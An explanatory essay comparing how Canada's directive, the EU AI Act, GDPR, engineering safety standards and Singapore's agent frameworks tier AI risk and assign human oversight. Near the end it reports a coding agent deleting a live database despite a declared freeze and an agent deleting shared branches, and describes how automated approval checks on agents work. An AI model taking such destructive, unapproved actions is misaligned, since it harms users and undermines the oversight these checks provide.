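Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal institutions rate the stakes before choosing the oversight, with one exception in the scoring. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope, and applies to systems they developed or bought after April 2020. It concerns decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit, pay a benefit or admit a person to the country. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or systems that departments use only for research.

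A department must complete a new assessment when it significantly changes a system, for example by using it on a different group of clients. Routine maintenance does not require a new assessment, nor does retraining that leaves the system's analytical abilities largely unchanged.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 risk questions in six areas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat weights each question by the risk it adds.

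| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and finances, and their reversibility | 20 | 52 |
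| Data | Personal information, security classification, data quality | 16 | 55 |

The score only partly measures the stakes. Impact supplies 52 of the 169 points, fewer than data does. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II, where a human does not have to make the final decision. Such a system is unlikely to exist, because software with effects that grave would almost certainly score points in other areas. But two systems that could do the same harm can be assigned different levels because one handles more sensitive data. The scoring rules have no override that raises the level for severe harm alone.

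The questionnaire also counts unknown risks as low, because the secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when they know least about the system. A department that has not yet studied how its software treats disabled applicants could therefore get a lower level than one that has studied this and found a problem. The second assessment, before launch, should correct some of this, because by then the department has a finished system to examine.

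### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the June 2025 amendments, sets out the proposed duties for each level. The table combines these duties with the current score ranges.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Human involvement | Outside experts to consult | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
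| I | 0–25% | System may decide; humans help with quality assurance and can override it | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Same as Level I | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two | Treasury Board |

The draft keeps the 2023 rule on who makes the final decision at Levels III and IV but defines the human's task more specifically. Officers must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. At the lower levels, where the 2023 text required no approval to launch a system, the draft adds human quality assurance, the power to override, and sign-off by a senior official.

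Other duties increase with the level. Under the draft, a Level I system needs only a published, plain-language account of how it works. From Level II upwards, when the department refuses a client a benefit or service, it must also explain that particular decision to the client, including how officers used the system's output. Staff training becomes more technical at Level III.

The draft would also have departments record complaints and every human override of the system, then use those records to find and correct problems. The records could help test whether human review is useful. An officer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is probably not catching them. However, override counts alone cannot show what share of errors an officer catches, because they leave out the errors the officer missed.

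### The discount for mitigation

The exception to the strict order is the 15% deduction for departments with strong mitigation. A department qualifies if it scores at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means at least 62.

The deduction removes the requirement for a human decision only when a project's raw score is between roughly 86 and 100 points, because it then lowers the project from Level III to Level II. Above that range, even perfect mitigation leaves a project at Level III or higher. Projects with raw scores of roughly 128 to 150 can fall from Level IV to Level III. A human must still make the final decisions in these projects, but the deputy head can approve the projects in place of the Treasury Board.

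This is a much smaller departure than counting a reviewer with a supposed catch rate of 90%, which cut the construction company's figure from $1,000 to $100. Its weakness is that departments can earn the deduction partly through measures that don't prevent wrong decisions. Checks on data quality may well prevent some, but better privacy protection won't make the system any less likely to refuse a benefit to someone who qualifies, and it can still earn the points that remove the officer from that decision. Many of the measures will also still be plans, because departments first answer the questions during design.

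Canada could keep the reward and avoid this effect by using the raw score to set the human's role and the reduced score to set the other duties. The tool already calculates both scores.

### What departments have published

Departments must publish their final assessments on the government's open data portal, and individual results give some idea of which tools are rated at the lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low for a deduction. The tool is rated at Level I. According to the project description, officers recalculate a client's file if the client asks about it. That helps people who notice something odd, but probably few others. PSPC, Canada's public works department, designed an AI assistant to help clear a backlog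 of federal pay cases, and the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates it at Level II.

Outsiders can see the points in these documents but often not the reasoning behind them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the published assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications, alongside applicants' discussions on Reddit. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written explanation, so the assessment contained little about how the department used the system or whom it affected. Readers therefore had little information for checking the answers.

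The online form also makes it hard to rate the risk without thinking about what the rating will require. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such questionnaires, notes that the Canadian tool calculates the score in real time as the respondent answers. An official can watch the total approach 51%, knowing that above that line a human must make every final decision. Hiding the score until the respondent has finished would be an easy improvement, though an official who disliked the result could still fill in the form again.

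### Two reasons in the Grab case

PDPC reports two separate reasons why Grab lets its AI match drivers with passengers, and only one concerns risk. A poor match often does little or no harm to life, and the AI makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, too many for people to review. If each review took ten seconds, Grab would need over 800 reviewers working at any moment, and every passenger would wait longer for a car.

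On the strict view, the volume should have affected only the choice of oversight, not the tier. Here both reasons supported the same choice, so mixing them did no harm. If one match in 20 is poor and wastes 20 cents' worth of someone's time, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 1 cent of expected loss per match. Ten seconds of review costs more than that at any wage above $3.60 an hour. Grab could have left its matches unreviewed for that reason, without mentioning the volume.

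The volume of decisions alone would be a poor reason to forgo human review. Software that assigns ambulances to emergency calls could also make decisions too quickly for review to be practical, but a bad choice could kill someone.

Grab's assessment of the harm is also open to question, because "harm to life" is a narrow measure for a service that drivers depend on for their income. The matching model takes account of the trips and locations that drivers prefer, and a flaw in it could send some drivers worse trips for months. Someone approving matches one at a time would probably never notice the pattern, but Grab's continuing review of the model's overall performance could reveal it if the review compares results between drivers. Approving each match would therefore be the wrong safeguard for this harm, even with unlimited staff. Grab reports that it has built and deployed more than 1,000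 AI and machine learning models, and the type of harm to guard against will differ for many of them.

### When nobody can review the action

The harder case is an action that is both dangerous and impossible to review. Suppose the construction company's suppliers insist on instant payment, which leaves the clerk no time to review the payments. An organisation in this position could lower the tier, forbid the automation or find another safeguard.

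Lowering the tier is the worst of these. Faster payments don't reduce the expected loss from fraud, which is still $1,000 per payment. A lower tier would only remove the warning that the company has an unsolved problem.

Any rule that requires a human decision in the top tiers also forbids automating that decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) allows a department to give, as its reason for automating, that people could not do the task in a reasonable time. If the project then scores at Level III, a human must still make the final decision. A department that cannot comply has to request an exception. It identifies the requirement, explains why it can't meet it, and gets approval from an assistant deputy minister and its chief information officer before applying to a government-wide review board. This process is slow, but unlike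 quietly lowering the score, it leaves a record of who accepted the risk and why.

A ban can also do harm, because whoever does the work instead may do it worse. If the company's own staff pay fraudsters 2% of the time, taking the task away from the agent raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $2,000. The company should compare the agent with the people who would replace it, and it may find that neither meets the $500 limit without further protection.

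A safeguard that does not need a person at the moment of the action is often better. The company could limit instant payments to new bank details to $40,000, which would cut the expected loss to $400 at most. Or it could pay instantly only to accounts it has used before and hold other payments for two days while the supplier confirms the change. If confirmation stopped 60% of the frauds, the expected loss would again be $400, although some suppliers would no longer be paid instantly.

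These measures reduce residual risk as a clerk does, so the company has to test them too. A payment limit is easier to test than a clerk's attention, because anyone can try to send $50,000 and see whether the system refuses. Confirmation by the supplier is less reliable, since a fraudster who controls the supplier's email account can confirm the change. If no combination of measures brings the loss below $500, the company has to stop making these payments or have someone senior openly raise the $500 limit.

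## The case for counting the human's role in the rating

People who hold the second view think risk comes from a program and its users together. A program that finds the laws relevant to a claim for benefits can do little harm, because an official still has to read the claim and decide it, but one that refuses the claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent. On this view, a rater who put both programs in the same tier because both deal with benefits would ignore the most important difference between them.

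Holders of this view also object to inherent risk on technical grounds. When software acts by itself, a rater can estimate the harm that would follow without a reviewer. But when software only informs someone, nothing happens without that person, so the rater has to assume something about how people use the output. The cautious assumption, that they always follow it, is a reasonable worst case for the recommendation "refuse this claim", but it makes little sense for a list of laws, which doesn't propose a decision.

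Another argument is that counting the human's role gives companies a reason to offer safer designs. Suppose a software company could sell the benefits office either a program that decides claims or one that finds documents for officials. If both carried the same legal duties, the company would gain nothing by offering the document finder, which is safer, and the office might as well buy whichever program saves more staff time.

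### Control in safety engineering

Engineers counted human control in risk ratings long before anyone drafted laws on AI. The car standard ISO 26262 adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability measures how likely the driver or another road user is to avoid harm once a fault occurs. Level 1 means at least 99% of drivers could do so, level 2 at least 90%, and level 3 fewer than 90%. The total of the three ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D.

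A lane-keeping system might wrongly steer a car towards oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on crash can kill, and people drive on such roads often, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. Controllability depends on how hard the system's motor can turn the wheel.

| | Powerful motor | Motor with limited force |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure | 4 | 4 |
| Controllability | 3 (fewer than 90% of drivers can stay in lane) | 1 (at least 99% can) |
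| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Safety level | ASIL D | ASIL B |

The crash would be just as bad in either car, but it would happen much less often in the one with the limited motor. If 60% of drivers could overcome the powerful motor, 400 of every 1,000 such faults would end in a crash, compared with at most 10 with the limited motor. A danger rating that left out the driver would be the same for both designs.

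The standard requires engineers to rate the hazard as if the car had no built-in safety mechanisms, even if they already plan to include some. They count the driver but leave out, for example, a second computer that would switch off the steering motor. This is probably because an ordinary car always has a driver, whereas the rating is meant to determine how reliable the built-in mechanisms must be.

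Engineers also need evidence for their claims about drivers. For level 2, the standard accepts a test in which 20 drivers all cope with the fault. That result shows with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers could cope, slightly less than the 90% the level requires. Proving 99% in the same way would take 299 drivers without a single failure, and the standard says such a test may not be feasible. A benefits office that claimed its officials stop 99% of wrong refusals would face the same problem, because it would have to slip 299 wrong recommendations into their work and see them catch every one.

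The comparison with drivers calls for caution. ISO 26262 assumes that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys traffic law. A driver also feels the wheel pull the wrong way, while an official reading a plausible but mistaken recommendation may have no sign that anything is wrong.

For software, the US Department of Defense's safety standard MIL-STD-882E (2012) replaces the probability of failure with the software's degree of control over the hazard. According to the standard, that probability is too hard to estimate because most military software is written for one application and has no useful failure history. Engineers combine the degree of control with severity to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most analysis and testing.

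| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody and nothing can safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on the software's information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
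| Influential: informs an operator's decision, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software that could kill someone has an index of 1 if it acts alone and 3 if it only influences an operator. Autonomous software also gets an index of 3 if the worst it could do is injure someone badly enough to miss a few days of work. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth. At index 3, they can skip analysing the detailed design and the code.

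The "catastrophic" column limits how much human control can reduce the rating. Software that relies on an operator to act immediately stays at index 1, the same as software that nobody can stop. The rating becomes less severe only when independent backups exist or when avoiding the accident doesn't depend on the operator at all. Under a rule like this, having the construction company's clerk as the only barrier to fraud would reduce the rating little or not at all.

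### The European Union's list and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places extensive duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo a third-party assessment. This covers some medical devices and lifts, for example. Otherwise it becomes high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas:

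- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas count. The list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, scoring credit, and screening job applicants, but not booking meeting rooms for a court.

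The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified every system with a listed use as high-risk, whatever part a person played in the decision. During the negotiations, legislators made the human's role count by adding Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

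The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of tasks that could and could not qualify.

| Condition | Could qualify | Could not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
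| Improving a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing that a completed eligibility check differs from similar earlier ones | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding legal provisions and internal guidance for an official | Recommending how to decide the case |

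A provider needs to meet only one condition and does not have to separately assess how much risk remains. To compensate, the European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, since each is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Predicting from people's records who will repay a debt is profiling, but simply grouping people by age or height may not be. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that systems used in recruitment, credit, migration and law enforcement usually profile people. The human's role therefore makes no difference to the tier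 for much of the commercial software on the list.

The ban on profiling also protects staff. The Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a system might qualify under the third condition, but if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

### When software ranks and a person decides

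The draft guidelines treat whether a use is on the list separately from whether an exception applies. Only the system's intended purpose determines whether its use is on the list, and the Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Software that evaluates people's eligibility for benefits is therefore on the list even if an official makes every final decision. For the exceptions, the official's role can help to show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software only improves finished work. But a provider cannot obtain a lower tier just by requiring someone to approve the output.

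This counts the human more narrowly than the construction company's manager did by assuming a high catch rate. Under the guidelines, a provider mostly has to show that the software contributes little to the decision, and a skilled reviewer cannot make up for software that contributes a lot. The exception for detecting patterns is unusual because the quality of the review matters. If the software's comparison leads someone to change a completed decision, that person must first reconsider the evidence behind the original decision along with the discrepancy.

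Software that ranks cases will usually be high-risk even if a person makes every decision. The European Commission regards scores and rankings as value judgements that affect the assessment, which rules out the exception for narrow procedural tasks. It also says a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a "decisive role", which rules out the exception for preparatory tasks. In its example, a system that handles visa files may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents, suggest the next step or assess whether an applicant is credible.

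A ranking can warrant strict treatment even when the official is free to ignore it, because it can determine whose case gets read. Suppose a benefits office receives 500 applications for emergency help each week and its officials have time to read 100 before the money runs out. If they start at the top of the software's list, the ranking effectively determines which 400 people are turned down without anyone opening their files. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a tool for ranking job candidates is high-risk where its scores are the primary input to the decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, the classification in the Commission's examples consistently depends on whether the AI materially influences decisions about individuals.

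The boundary is less clear for software that selects information without recommending anything. A program that searches for legal provisions could return mostly grounds for refusing a claim, because most of the text it learned from came from refusals. It would then influence decisions while appearing only to prepare them. An exempt system must have no material influence on decisions, so such a program should not qualify, but its provider may not notice the bias until officials have used it for months.

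Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system into modules. Suppose one module extracts an applicant's income from bank statements, another compares it with the legal limit, and a third drafts the refusal letter. Each might look procedural, but together they evaluate eligibility, so the Commission would assess them as one system. It treats AI agents the same way when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

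General-purpose products raise a similar problem, because their providers may not describe a specific use. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the advertising promotes them.

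### The provider's assessment and the oversight duties

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exception. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must document the system's purpose, which listed use it falls under, which condition for an exception it meets and why it does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can demand the assessment, re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

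In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Exempt systems still have duties that ordinary software does not, so Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that they form a separate risk level, which the Commission's four-level pyramid of AI risks leaves out.

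Customers can also check a provider's classification by looking up an exempt system in the database. Osborne Clarke expect them to refuse to buy if they disagree with the classification. Customers have good reason to check, because using a misclassified system could expose them to legal claims too.

If no exception applies, human oversight becomes a duty. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

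- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Apart from the two-person check for biometric matches, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision, so human-over-the-loop monitoring can be enough. Article 14 is more flexible in this respect than the two higher levels of Canada's directive.

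These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

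A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The European Commission says high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the July amendment delays the rules for those authorities.

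The guidelines are not final either. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July, and in September its AI Act help site still presented them as a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

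### Decisions based solely on automated processing

An older EU law gives the human's role even more weight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

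The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR makes human involvement part of the classification. The article applies when a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, but not when an officer considers the software's advice and genuinely decides, even though the applicant loses the same loan.

The reasons for the rule go beyond accuracy. In 1978, France barred courts from basing judgements of human behaviour on automated profiles. When the Commission proposed EU-wide data protection rules in 1992, it warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. Defenders of the rule also argue that judging a person entirely by a profile violates their dignity by treating them as a collection of data. They cite the right to be heard as well, because software uses only the facts its designers thought to include. A claimant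 who missed a deadline while in hospital can explain this to an official, but an online form may have no field for the explanation.

On this reasoning, a person may be entitled to a human decision even if humans make more mistakes than the software. The formula for when a review is worth its cost leaves out this entitlement. For example, a benefits office could still owe claimants a chance to talk to a reviewer even if its reviewers barely reduce wrong refusals.

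The Court of Justice considered what "solely" means in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

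In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that treating scoring only as preparation would leave a gap in applicants' protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender that made it would usually be unable to explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

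The judgment shifts the focus from who formally decides to whose output determines the result. A lender that follows a score in 99% of cases clearly draws strongly on it, but the judgment does not set a threshold. The law may also change, because the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. In July 2026, Paul Weiss described the GDPR amendments as still going through a separate legislative process.

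### The nominal human

The main objection to counting the human's role is that an organisation can add a person who changes nothing and then claim the lower tier. Suppose a benefits office has software that recommends whether to grant each claim, and an official who must approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, the official has only 96 seconds per claim to read the application, check the evidence and write down a reason. The official can do little except agree in that time, even though the office's procedures describe them as the decision-maker.

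People who prefer to rate the stakes first consider the human's role the easiest factor to manipulate. Adding "an official makes the final decision" to a manual takes a minute, while making software more accurate may take months. A lower tier can also remove the rules most likely to expose a false description of the official's work. Under the AI Act, for example, an exempt system does not have to meet Article 14, and its users have no duty under Article 26 to give the overseer training, authority and support.

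Defenders reply that a rater should count the human's role only if the human has real influence on the decision. EU data protection authorities took this position in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR. They require oversight to be meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result without influencing it, the decision remains solely automated.

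An office can measure that influence by giving the same closed cases to two groups of officials and reversing the software's recommendation for one group. This would be a better test than counting overrides, which is not enough, as with the Canadian records. If officials refused 12% of the claims marked "grant" and 88% of the same claims marked "refuse", the recommendation would be changing the outcome in about three-quarters of cases, and the office could not honestly call the software preparatory.

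Such evidence is hard to use under the AI Act because a provider classifies its system before selling it, when no official has used it yet. The exemption in Article 6(3) also depends on the task the provider intends the system to perform. A research tool for officials could therefore qualify as preparatory at launch and stay exempt on paper even as busy officials gradually began to treat its first search result as the answer. SCHUFA's score, by contrast, fell under Article 22 of the GDPR because of how lenders used it.

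Documentation helps with this up to a point. A provider that must explain in writing why its system is only preparatory, and register it where customers and authorities can look, takes a risk if the explanation is false. But the document gives only the provider's view of the system, so an authority would still have to visit the benefits office to learn that officials have 96 seconds per claim.

Narrow exceptions are probably the best protection, because they depend mainly on the software's task. An inspector can run a program to see whether it ranks claimants or recommends refusals, without judging how attentive the officials are. However, narrow exceptions also leave some well-supervised systems in the high-risk tier. An office whose officials spend an hour on every claim and often reject the software's advice would be classified the same as the office that allows 96 seconds. People who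 think risk depends on both the software and its users will find that wasteful. Those who would rate the stakes first will reply that the careful office can easily meet Article 14 and loses little by having to prove it.

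## The case for rating each action as an agent takes it

An AI agent can take actions with very different stakes in quick succession. Within a minute, a hotel's agent might read tomorrow's bookings, email a guest about a late arrival and delete a database that it mistakes for an old copy. A single risk tier for the whole agent would be too strict for the first action or too lax for the last.

Some people prefer to rate each action when the agent proposes it, because the rater can then know which database, which guest or how much money is involved. They can still disagree about whether the rating should take the human reviewer into account.

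*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking an agent's authority every time it uses a tool. The idea comes from computer security, where the principle of complete mediation requires a check on every attempt at access. In one example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the agent finds a seat for $847. When the agent tries to pay, a checking program can compare the amount and the card with the user's request and a spending limit of $1,500. Someone who rated the agent before launch would have known only that it makes payments.

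The law still mostly rates whole systems, not individual actions. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act has no category for agents, and an agent's legal duties depend on its field of use, its external actions and the people it affects. A customer service agent that issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, but it can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's possible actions and the people they affect. A company with this inventory has already done much of the work needed to rate each action separately.

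A 2025 incident shows what can happen when an agent's actions are not rated as it takes them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a publicised trial, although the user had explicitly declared a freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a snapshot, and the vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. A rule that blocked any deletion of live data until a person approved it would have protected the database, provided that the platform, not the agent, enforced it.

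### Singapore's risk factors for agents

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework for agents, updated in June 2026, lists factors that affect how severe a failure would be and how likely it is.

| Factor | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Field of use and tolerance for error | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
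| Access to external systems | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other organisations |
| Scope of actions | Reading a database | Changing a database |
| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Complexity of the task | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
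| Exposure to external systems | Trusted internal documents | The open web |
| Outside provider | Agent built in-house | Vendor that discloses little |
| Complexity of the system | One agent working in sequence | Several agents making decisions together |

External systems appear under both headings because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them. IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs for the factors, which it presents as a way to judge a proposed use of an agent before launch. Some factors, such as who built the agent, stay the same across actions, while others, especially scope and reversibility, can change with every action. An organisation could assess the stable factors once and have a program check only the changing ones while the agent runs.

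*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, rates single actions in this way. It rates the harm an action directly does separately from the number of people or systems it touches. Leaking passwords to a thousand people gets the same rating for direct harm as leaking them to one person, but a higher rating for scale. The framework also separately rates reversibility and how heavily other systems depend on the component the agent changes.

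IMDA advises organisations to require human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

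A list drawn up before launch can cover most of these, but unusual behaviour is visible only while the agent is working. IMDA also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests high-risk approvals could require a written reason. If no supervisor is available, or the agent tries something for which no approval policy exists, the default should be to refuse. In IMDA's case studies, the bank OCBC and the recruitment company X0PA keep people at critical decision points.

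An organization can rate actions as well as agents. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and uses the level to decide how thoroughly to review an agent before launch. Before it allows the highest levels, MSD is adding a program that enforces its policies while agents run.

### How autonomy turns the steps into a loop

IMDA counts autonomy as a factor in likelihood, and says elsewhere that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how much people are involved. The rating therefore depends on the oversight it is supposed to determine.

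Suppose the hotel's agent issues refunds by itself. The hotel rates the agent's autonomy as high, which makes an error likely, so refunds go in the high tier and a manager must approve them. But needing approval gives the agent less autonomy, so if the hotel repeats the rating, the likelihood of an error falls, refunds drop to the medium tier and the manager no longer has to approve them. The agent then has high autonomy again, so the next rating puts refunds back in the high tier.

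The hotel can break the loop by rating the agent as if it acted alone, as people who rate the stakes first would recommend. It could also define autonomy more narrowly. IMDA's description of the likelihood factor mentions only whether the agent follows a set procedure or plans its own work, and a manager's approval does not change that. AURA-Eval rates oversight separately, giving full marks to an action that requires confirmation and none to one that runs automatically. Anyone who wants the inherent risk can leave that rating out, which would be impossible if a formula had already combined everything into a single score.

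### Dayos and its three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore business software company, has published one of the clearest examples of tiers for an agent's work. IMDA's case study describes how Dayos replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

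| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the employee who asked confirms it |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the accounting structure, failed connections between programs | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
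| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releasing software for live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

Engineers therefore handle about 400 of every 1,000 tickets. For the other 600, the agent records its reasoning and confidence, and a reviewer checks a selection in a biweekly audit. The employee's confirmation in Tier 1 is a weak safeguard because employees can tell whether a new password works but probably not whether the agent has given them more access than their job requires.

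As with PDPC's matrix, scoring the feasibility of review could move a dangerous action into a lower tier. That doesn't seem to have happened at Dayos, which describes its tiers entirely by severity and reversibility and doesn't let the agent take actions in the top tier. Ghanem's scheme for security software handles the problem more safely. If an action has to happen faster than a person could review it, the agent may take it only within limits that a responsible person has set in advance, and only if someone can undo the action or an independent check can verify it.

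Ticket types can also overlap. Access requests are in Tier 1 and changes to permissions are in Tier 3, but giving someone access usually means changing their permissions. A request to see the staff canteen menu and a request to see everyone's salaries could both be filed as access requests. Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to risk, because Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but an employee who has already seen the salaries will still know them.

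Dayos fixed the tier of each ticket type before launch, so the only part of the rating that happens live is the agent's decision about which type each new ticket is. If the agent mistakes a security change for a routine request, the ticket skips the engineer it should have gone to.

### Sorting actions while the agent runs

Coding agents work in smaller steps than Dayos's agent and can take hundreds a day, so their makers usually combine fixed rules with live checks. Tencent's CodeBuddy lets the agent read files freely but requires approval before it edits them, runs a command or contacts a website. Approval for edits lasts one session. Approval for a command can be permanent, but CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its agent edit files in the user's own directories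 but requires approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job.

The AI company Anthropic goes further in its coding agent, Claude Code, by letting an AI model replace most of the human approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of approval requests anyway, and that some had turned the requests off altogether. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

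- Read-only actions, such as searching files, go ahead.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the developer can review them later in the project's record of changes.
- Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to an automated check.

A fast filter examines each action in the last group and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data or weakening security, and considers whether the user asked for the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (unfinished lines of work on a program), and the agent started deleting branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies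 on their own computer.

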